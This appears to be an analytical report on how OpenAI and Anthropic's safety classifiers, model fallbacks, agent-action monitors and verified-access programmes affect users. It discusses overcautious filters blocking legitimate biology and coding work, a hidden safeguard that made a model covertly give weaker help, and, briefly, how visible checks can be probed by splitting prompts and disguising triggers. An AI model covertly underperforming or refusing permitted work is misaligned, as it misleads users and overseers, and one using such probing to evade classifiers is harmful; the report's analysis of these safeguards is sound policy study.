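The help page said that users who didn't want to wait could retry the request on Luna, which doesn't use these additional checks but still has the two-stage monitoring. The switch was optional, and OpenAI promised that this control wouldn't change models silently. Leaving the choice to users is useful because only they know whether their question needs the stronger model. An administrator can use Luna to get a quick explanation of a simple command, but wait for the stronger model when working on a difficult diagnosis.

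A mistaken flag was harder to correct. Users could mark a response with a thumbs-down, but this didn't immediately remove the account checks. According to the page, a notice didn't by itself mean OpenAI had found a violation, which is useful reassurance for someone whose ordinary work triggered it.

A later version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still warns of delays and blocks but no longer mentions account-wide checks or the retry on Luna. It names no models, so it doesn't show whether either feature still applies to later releases listed on OpenAI's *Research* page, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

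### When one user's flag affects others

Developers who build OpenAI's models into their products face another problem, because one account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delayed streaming, which withholds all text from the user until a check has passed, as the mildest response to a suspicious user. Repeated high-risk requests can lead to errors and a warning email to the developer. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the developer's organisation loses access to the model.

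Developers can limit this damage by sending a *safety identifier*, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who it is. For models with strong cyber abilities, including GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a whole organisation may temporarily lose access if it doesn't send these identifiers. If it does, OpenAI can cut off only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. Identifiers don't make the classifier more accurate, but they reduce the number of people its mistakes affect. If an application has 10,000 users and one of them sets off the limit, the identifier can keep the other 9,999 from losing the service.

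Under the general rules, OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier that it has blocked for a high-confidence violation. A mistaken block does far more harm than a few seconds of delay, so OpenAI needs much stronger evidence to block someone than to pause an answer.

### Rerouting on GPT-5.3-Codex

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a fallback that could inconvenience legitimate users more. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. Automated monitors checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining the verification programme.

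OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security, and asked users to report mistakes. It expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but did not say how many users were wrongly flagged.

The notices also came late. When OpenAI published its explanation, only a test version of the Codex command-line program showed a message about rerouting, and the company promised to add it to other versions within days. Developers could check their request logs to see which model had responded, but until the notices arrived, anyone who didn't check could have spent hours rewriting instructions for GPT-5.3-Codex without knowing that GPT-5.2 was answering.

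OpenAI said it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. Five months later, with GPT-5.6, it still flagged some accounts, but the consequence was milder. A wrongly flagged user had to wait longer for Sol instead of getting answers from an older model.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it initially hid one of the model's safeguards from users. The fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology were visible, but for work on frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 was designed to give less effective help without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

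Anthropic hid the restrictions because users can probe a visible safeguard. For example, if one sentence in a 64-sentence prompt sets off a check, an attacker can find it in six attempts by repeatedly splitting the suspect part in half and testing one half, and can then disguise it. A visible check therefore also has to catch disguised versions, many of which resemble legitimate requests. If the attacker can't tell when the check has fired, a narrower rule may be enough. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said from its developer account that this allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

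Some evidence suggests that feedback could help attackers. OpenAI gave testers at UK AISI live access to its classifiers' verdicts on GPT-5.6 and the exact wording of its policy. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI points out that ordinary attackers don't have the verdicts or the policy wording. But no comparable team worked without them, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed to the testers' success.

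Even if hiding a check greatly reduces false positives, each one may do more harm than it would with a visible check. With the invented costs above, a false positive costs $2 when the restriction is hidden and 10 cents when the fallback is visible. If legitimate users sent all the requests in that 0.03% of traffic, the hidden restrictions would cost $600 per million requests. A visible fallback would cost the same if it flagged 0.6% of traffic, twenty times as much.

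This comparison still leaves out people the classifier never flagged. Once AI researchers knew about the policy, they had reason to wonder whether any poor answer was a mistake or deliberate. Users also can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to find them.

Secrecy may also have been a weak defence against the organisations Anthropic most wanted to stop. A company that trains large models can run the code it receives and measure its speed, or compare Fable 5's work with another model's. A student or small laboratory is less likely to have the equipment for this. The hidden restriction could therefore have misled wrongly flagged users more reliably than rival developers.

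Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said Anthropic was weakening a tool he relied on "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. The day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguards visible.

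Anthropic would now tell users when a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and would give developers using its API a reason for each refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its original argument. The change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about the restriction itself, and Willison wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusal entirely.

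### Visible fallback on newer Claude models

Anthropic has kept visible fallbacks on later models, but the response to a flagged request now depends on its subject. The table summarises the rules that Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Flagged request | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
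| Dual-use biology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on frontier AI models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Choosing the fallback model by subject reduces the loss of quality. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to answer biology questions that Opus 5.5 shouldn't, so a biologist's flagged question drops by only one model. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has the same restriction as Opus 5.5, so flagged requests to either model go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic offers no fallback for attempts to extract internal reasoning, perhaps because a competitor could learn from a weaker model's reasoning too.

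Anthropic shows a notice after every switch and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. But the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the check wrongly flags the third of a user's 20 messages, the weaker model could write 18 of the answers. Switching back may not help for long, because the flagged message remains in the conversation and can set off the check again, so Anthropic suggests editing it.

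The cause may also be something the user never wrote. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and its memory of earlier conversations. The administrator could ask for a summary of a security bulletin and trigger a fallback because the bulletin describes an attack. A notice that mentions only the change of model would leave the administrator looking for the problem in their own wording.

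Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. As with Fable 5, programs that connect directly to Claude get no fallback until the developer sets one up. Without one, a flagged request returns a code that normally signals success, with a separate field explaining why the answer stopped. A program that doesn't check this field could treat the missing answer as a finished one.

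Anthropic also uses billing to discourage probing. It charges for requests flagged for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract reasoning, even if it refuses them before the model has written anything. Someone who sends 10,000 test prompts therefore pays for all of them, and an honest user occasionally pays for a request refused by mistake. As of September 2026, Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it doesn't give the rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests refused before any output.

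Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, still has classifiers that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model without some of these restrictions, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

### Stopping an agent on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has checks for misuse by users and for unauthorised actions by the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model itself refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A wrongly suspected user may therefore get no answer from Astra, whereas with GPT-5.6 they may only have to wait.

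The check on Astra's own actions runs whenever the model uses tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". It examines the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model has misunderstood its instructions, for example when it deletes data or transfers sensitive files. If the check flags an action, ChatGPT and Codex may pause the task and prompt the user to review the action before continuing. In software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can interrupt long-running tasks, as well as work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

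At the 0.05% error rate used earlier, the monitor would wrongly stop about 9.5% of tasks that need 200 actions. If the stop is equally likely to come at any point in an eight-hour task, the developer loses an average of four hours' work unless the program has saved its progress. A pause in Codex only delays the task until the user returns, though that may not be until morning if the agent pauses at midnight.

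OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says developers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation. It also says the monitor works in the background, so an action may already be complete when the flag arrives. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep asking for human approval before consequential actions, even with the monitor running.

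## Should verified users face weaker checks?

A network administrator and an intruder can type the same question, and a check based only on the text must treat them alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch a program or break into it. Biologists have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might want much the same help.

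Under trusted access, the operator checks who a user is and what work they do, then applies weaker restrictions to those who pass.

### One threshold for two groups

The best threshold may differ between two groups if they differ in what share of their requests is harmful, or in how much harm results from missing a harmful request or blocking a harmless one. If it does, a shared threshold will be wrong for at least one group.

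Suppose a service receives a million requests a month. The public sends 990,000, of which 20 are harmful. Security professionals send the other 10,000, and together they send one harmful request every ten months. Each harmful request that gets through costs $2,000. Wrongly blocking a request costs $0.50 if it came from the public and $5 if it came from a professional, who loses paid work. A loose setting catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.02% of the public's requests and 2% of the professionals'. A strict setting catches 95% but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the public's requests and 10% of the professionals'.

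| Monthly cost | Public | Professionals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose for everyone | $8,099 | $1,040 | $9,139 |
| Strict for everyone | $2,495 | $5,010 | $7,505 |
| Strict for the public, loose for professionals | $2,495 | $1,040 | $3,535 |

Separate settings cost less than half as much as the better shared one. The gain shrinks if attackers forge credentials or steal a verified account. If *x* of the public's harmful requests a month come through verified accounts instead, the saving compared with a strict setting for everyone is

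*BK* − (*h* + *x*) · Δ*R* · *M*,

where *B* is the number of false blocks avoided, *K* the cost of each, *h* the number of harmful requests that professionals send anyway, Δ*R* the difference in recall and *M* the cost of a miss. Here that comes to $3,970 − $300*x*, so the saving disappears once about 13 of the 20 harmful requests come from impostors. If a miss cost $20,000, little more than one would be enough. An operator can't treat *x* as fixed either, because a looser verified setting gives attackers more reason to fake their way in.

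### What the programmes offer

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026 and now has three. The table gives the terms as of late 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness.

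| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
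| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

The network administrator needs none of these tiers to install a known patch, but proving that an intruder could exploit the flaw might require Defense Access.

For Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. It asks organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities and the work they plan to do. The key makes an account much harder to steal and so lowers *x*, but it doesn't protect against applicants who lie.

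Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers of access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a registration number and attest to security controls, such as replacing access keys every week. For Red Team Access, a company's internal team must also show an established security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a security flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

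Passing these reviews loosens only some restrictions. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards but keeps those for biology in place, and it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Both companies limit ordinary approval to internal work, so a firm must go through a separate process to use the looser settings to serve customers.

OpenAI also limits which models have looser checks for Blue users. They get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they have to choose between a newer model and a looser check. Red users get both, though they need another approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

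Verified users accept closer monitoring in exchange for weaker blocking. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, except organisations that already have an exemption, and people may review automated flags by default. OpenAI doesn't grant zero data retention with Daybreak, and it says organisations that obtain it separately face additional checks on individual requests. Retained records can help an operator notice an attack that unfolds over weeks and close the account, but the operator can't take back a single dangerous answer once the user has received it.

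Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development, because so many dual-use questions are passed to another model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites researchers to apply.

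As with the 5.2 versions, the public gets Fable 5.1 and approved users get Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

OpenAI's equivalent for biology is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause some researchers "high friction", but biologists outside those institutions can't use the program to get around them.

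### How much does verification change?

OpenAI has compared its cyber tiers by testing internally how often its models comply with requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% in the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through the Red tier, complied with 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

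Blue made so little difference because Sol itself still refused nearly everything in the test, even though OpenAI had removed the separate cyber screening. Loosening a classifier helps a verified user very little if the model refuses the same requests.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the requests were legitimate, so these figures aren't false positive rates. One published example is a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, with no indication of whose computer it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, which could be justified only by who was asking. The test also covers the kind of work Red is meant for, so it doesn't measure whether Blue reduces refusals in malware analysis or incident response, Blue's main purpose.

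Neither company's cyber programme pages give an approval rate, a measured waiting time or a false positive rate for verified users. Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Anthropic could measure the effect of approval without lengthening the average wait. Red Team applications already wait in a queue, so it could review a random half first and compare how often its checks stop legitimate work in that half and in the half still waiting.

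### The friction of getting verified

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target decision time. Users who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. These waits may be tolerable for planned work, but a company that discovers an intruder needs to analyse the malware the same day, so it has to apply for access in advance.

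Applying also takes time and money that only frequent users recover quickly. Suppose an application takes three hours, worth $50 each, and requires a $30 security key, for a total of $180. If the 10,000 professional requests in the earlier example come from 100 people, each person avoids eight false blocks a month, saving $40 in total, and recovers the $180 in four and a half months. A student who sends a tenth as many requests would need nearly four years. Most students would sensibly not apply, so they would still face the strict setting.

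Some people can't apply for the access they need. In August OpenAI said approved individuals could have Blue or Red, but by November it had closed Red to individual applications, apart from some existing exceptions. Anthropic likewise restricts individuals to Defense Access. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real may be as skilled as a corporate red team and still be unable to get the same access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, which excludes new firms and one-person firms, however skilled.

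Applicants give up privacy by handing over identity documents and by letting the operator keep their work. Retention is a particular problem for security teams, whose prompts may describe unpatched flaws in their own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control, which would help large customers more than individuals.

Verification can also go wrong after approval. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Stronger protection against account theft can also lock out the owner, since someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

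### Do the benefits justify separate rules?

The case for tiers is strongest for cyber defenders, whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that when the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk.

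Early access may also give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* presents wider access as the next step. The argument for early access weakens once attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere. A harmful request that the check misses then adds less harm, so the operator has a reason to loosen the check for everyone, not just for verified users.

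Verification can work if it lowers the share of malicious users enough, even though a passport proves only who someone is and not what they intend. Suppose one applicant in 100 is malicious, and reviewers approve 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. About one in 1,600 approved users would then be malicious. A traceable identity may also deter some people who would misuse an anonymous account.

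But the 5% figure is an average, and the most dangerous applicants may be the most convincing. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply through a real laboratory with qualified staff. If its applicants passed as often as honest ones, they would make up the same share of verified users as of applicants. When a miss is catastrophic, very few impostors are also enough to erase the gain from separate settings, so it's reasonable to demand much more evidence for pathogen research than for malware analysis. Operators could estimate how many impostors pass by paying testers to apply under false pretences, much as they already pay people to attack classifiers.

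Verifying the user doesn't make the model safer. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning that the model may act against its user's wishes. An honest penetration tester's agent could still move from the authorised server to someone else's. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to isolate the agent from sensitive systems and to have an automated reviewer examine actions that need extra permissions.

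Another objection is that tiers let a private company decide who gets advanced capabilities. The company also sets a uniform threshold, but it can do so without judging each applicant's profession, customers and country. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These may be sensible signs of risk, but refusing access because of them also burdens honest people for circumstances they can't change.

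Some people doubt the developers' view of the danger. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, appeared in June, before Anthropic had announced its life-science programme. It accused the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some scepticism about Anthropic's claim in September that it had found cases in which its systems could have aided biological weapons development. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement while the developer holds most of the evidence about misuse.

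These decisions would be fairer, without weakening the checks, if the company published its criteria, gave specific reasons for each refusal and allowed appeals to someone outside the company. Anthropic publishes general criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps a researcher who forgot to attach a certificate, but not one rejected because their government might compel them to hand over their access.

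## When is it reasonable to launch with checks known to be too strict?

A verification programme takes time to build, and until it opens, biologists get the same checks as everyone else. Anthropic had no such programme ready for life scientists when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it made the public biology filter stricter than it considered ideal. The filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, although Anthropic knew that many were harmless. The company promised to relax the filter later. OpenAI also started cautiously with GPT-5.6, but Anthropic has published both its reasons for starting strict and an account of how it relaxed the filter.

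### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Classifiers on earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it went further because it was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than AI models built specifically for proteins did. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

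Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model couldn't replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest contrary evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. But if all six teams had been equally good, teams without a specialist would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also didn't test laboratory work, where many projects fail.

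Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter. In August, it estimated that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. The broad filter caused those people little trouble. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects, yet its score of 53% was the highest recorded, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

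How much protection the filter gave depends on who would misuse the model. Anthropic mentions states with weapons programmes in its August explanation, but concedes in its system card that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing it, and so avoiding the filter. Anthropic doesn't believe that such states are making it a priority to get the model this way. If it is right, the filter may obstruct them as well as less capable groups.

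### How often the checks fired

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards, counting all classifiers together, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company report, gives a figure of 0.05% of queries, but that number does not appear in the launch announcement.

Both figures could be correct, since a rate of 0.05% per query works out to about 5% per session if each session has 100 queries. Sessions with coding agents can be that long, but few chats are.

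The lower figure may instead describe only the safeguard against helping to build frontier AI models. The article gives it alongside Anthropic's explanation of that safeguard, and it is close to the 0.03% of traffic Anthropic estimated for the original, hidden version. For the launch as a whole, "under 5% of sessions" is the better-supported figure.

Both numbers are overall rates, so neither describes what a biologist experienced. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* raises the same objection. If 3% of sessions were about biology and nine in ten of those fell back, biology would add only 2.7 percentage points to the total. Vals AI found that the classifiers stopped nearly all of its biology questions, which is a better guide to what biologists could expect.

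### Complaints after the launch

Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without switching models. Developments Today lists complaints involving sheep sequencing data, résumé edits, shopping lists and the word "cancer". Developer Addy Osmani lost access to Fable 5 while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trials. He found the safeguards' intent understandable but thought they caught too much around each risky subject.

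The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* says that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code silently switched models on him. The title refers to a fallback after a greeting. The classifiers also read a user's files and stored memory, so for someone who works on infectious diseases, those may have caused the fallback instead of the greeting.

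These anecdotes can't show how often the filter made mistakes, but they help distinguish blocks caused by a broad policy from blocks caused by an inaccurate classifier. The question about prions is a biology question, so the filter blocked it as Anthropic intended. Blocking a shopping list, which has nothing to do with biology, was an error even under the launch policy. Anthropic could allow the prion question by changing its rules, but it needed a more accurate classifier to stop flagging shopping lists.

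Anthropic didn't dispute that the checks were too strict. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, described them as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

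### The withdrawal and relaunch

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It addressed the directive with new safeguards and restored access by early July.

The relaunched model had stricter checks on programming, and Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would now fall back to Opus 4.8, Rentier Digital reported. When the benchmark project BridgeMind repeated its coding tests the day after the relaunch, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Opus 4.8 took over nine of the 12 TypeScript debugging tasks, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero. Nine zeros out of 12 would limit the average to 25 at most, so they alone could explain nearly the whole drop. Users lost much less than the scores suggest, because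 they still received answers from Opus 4.8.

it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes reports that words such as "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" set off the checks. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in the programming language Rust, so it appears in many ordinary programs.

These changes and complaints concern coding and cybersecurity, and nothing in them suggests that the withdrawal changed the biology filter, which Anthropic revised in August. In September, Anthropic also promised some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios. Whether those users then had fewer interventions than in June depends on how much the relaunch had increased them. If the relaunch had tripled their interventions, a 60% cut would leave them with 20% more than at the original launch.

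### The August revision

The biology filter follows a written constitution, like the classifiers described earlier, so Anthropic began by rewriting the rules to describe permitted uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the new version reached the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, 58 days after the launch, and was due to reach other companies' cloud services later.

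Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that orders requests from harmful, through dual-use research, to clearly harmless. Between dual-use research and the clearly harmless requests is a *safety margin* of requests that are very probably harmless but that the filter blocks anyway. This margin was very wide at launch, and the revision narrowed it by moving the boundary closer to dual-use research.

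A stricter threshold leaves a margin for the classifier's errors, and a classifier that is harder to fool needs a smaller margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones normally score at least 70, and a clever rewording can lower a score by 20 points. A threshold of 70 would miss many reworded attacks, while a threshold of 50 would catch them along with every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70. If retraining limits the effect of rewording to 5 points, the threshold can rise to 65 without letting more attacks through.

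Anthropic expected the revision to send far fewer questions about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology to a weaker model, and to give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the revision did much less for the professionals whom the Life Sciences Verification Program now serves.

Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier flags something outside its intended scope. That scope includes dual-use research, so when the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus, Anthropic counts the block as a success. Its claim that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates could therefore be true even if virologists can't use the model for most of their work.

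### Did the filter improve?

In Anthropic's own tests, the revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. This is a rough estimate of how much the launch filter overblocked. The drop in fallbacks across all subjects would be smaller, about 43% if half of them had been about biology.

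The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 were dangerous. The table shows two ways a new filter could stop 85% fewer.

| Invented result | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Total |
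|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| New filter, more accurate | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| New filter, less protective | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The more accurate filter would keep the same protection with far fewer false blocks. The less protective one lets through 40 dangerous requests that the old filter stopped. Anthropic could show which result is closer to the truth by running both versions on the same dangerous requests, including newly disguised ones, and publishing their miss rates.

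### Delay, start strict or start loose

A developer without a precise filter has three main choices.

| Choice | Who bears the cost in the meantime | What the developer learns | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the model | Everyone who would have used it | How the filter does on test attacks and on stored requests to older models | Benefits lost during the delay |
| Start strict and relax | Mainly legitimate users in the blocked field | Which harmless requests the filter stops | The departure of frustrated users |
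| Start loose and tighten | Victims of any misuse | How people use the model, and any misuse that someone detects | Dangerous answers already given |

A strict launch does biologists little harm compared with a delay. During a delay, they would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. With the strict launch, they still got Opus 4.8 for biology but could use Fable 5 for their other work. They were worse off only if they wasted time rewording questions, paid for blocked requests, or mistook the weaker model's answers for Fable 5's. A better argument for delay is that attackers can't try to break a filter on an unreleased model. A delay also makes more sense if the blocked field is the model's main use, because customers would get little use from, for example, a drug-design model that refuses questions about drug design.

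Biologists do lose something compared with a loose launch. Suppose the strict filter sends 200,000 more harmless questions a week to a weaker model, and each fallback costs the user 10 cents, as in the earlier example. The extra burden is $20,000 a week. If a biological attack would cost $10 billion, strictness is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than

$20,000 / $10 billion = 1 in 500,000

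each week. If each fallback instead costs $10 in lost research time, the filter has to lower the weekly chance by one in 5,000, or about 1% over a year. That is a much harder claim to defend. A treatment that reaches patients two months late can also do harm that nobody can reverse, so the irreversible losses aren't all on one side.

Each week of strict checks adds to both the burden and the risk averted, so keeping the strict period short doesn't by itself make it more worthwhile. The case for strictness weakens once a more precise filter can stop the same attacks, because the broad filter's extra blocks then no longer protect anyone.

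The need to learn from users is a weaker reason to launch with strict checks than it may seem. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives, and users report mistakes. But it could have found many of those mistakes before launch by running the filter, without blocking anything, on biology questions sent to older Claude models. Users also stop asking about a subject once they know the model won't answer, so a strict filter produces less evidence of its errors over time. Launching with the strict filter did give Anthropic time to retrain the classifier while people unaffected by it used the model.

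Starting with a strict filter makes it safer to test changes. The developer can run a looser filter in shadow, meaning without acting on its decisions, on the requests the strict filter has flagged. Reviewers then read the requests the looser filter would have passed. The weaker model still answers all the flagged requests during the test, so errors in the looser filter do no damage. Testing a stricter filter in shadow behind a loose one is just as easy, but users receive any dangerous answers the loose filter allows during the test.

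Excessive strictness is easier to discover and correct than excessive leniency, because people complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, while an attacker who gets a useful answer has good reason not to report it. This difference may also lead a developer to loosen the filter too much, since complaints drop immediately but any increase in misuse may stay hidden for months.

Tightening checks after launch can also disrupt users' work. Developers who had built their work around Fable 5 could no longer use it for some ordinary debugging after the relaunch. Starting with loose checks is reasonable when mistakes are small, visible and easy to correct, as with mild swearing in a shopping assistant, but it is a poor choice when a single answer could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

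### Making a promise to relax credible

Anthropic promised in June to narrow its safeguards as soon as possible but gave no date, so users couldn't know how long they would have to wait. It made a substantial change within two months, which makes its next promise more believable.

A developer can promise to publish a review by a certain date, reporting the current error rates, and at that point either loosen the filter or explain why it is keeping the strict one. Promising a looser filter by a fixed date would be unwise, because the replacement might not be ready. The developer should also say which restrictions it regards as temporary. Patients asking about their test results waited two months, but the public model is still closed to much professional virology, so for virologists the launch precaution has become a lasting policy.

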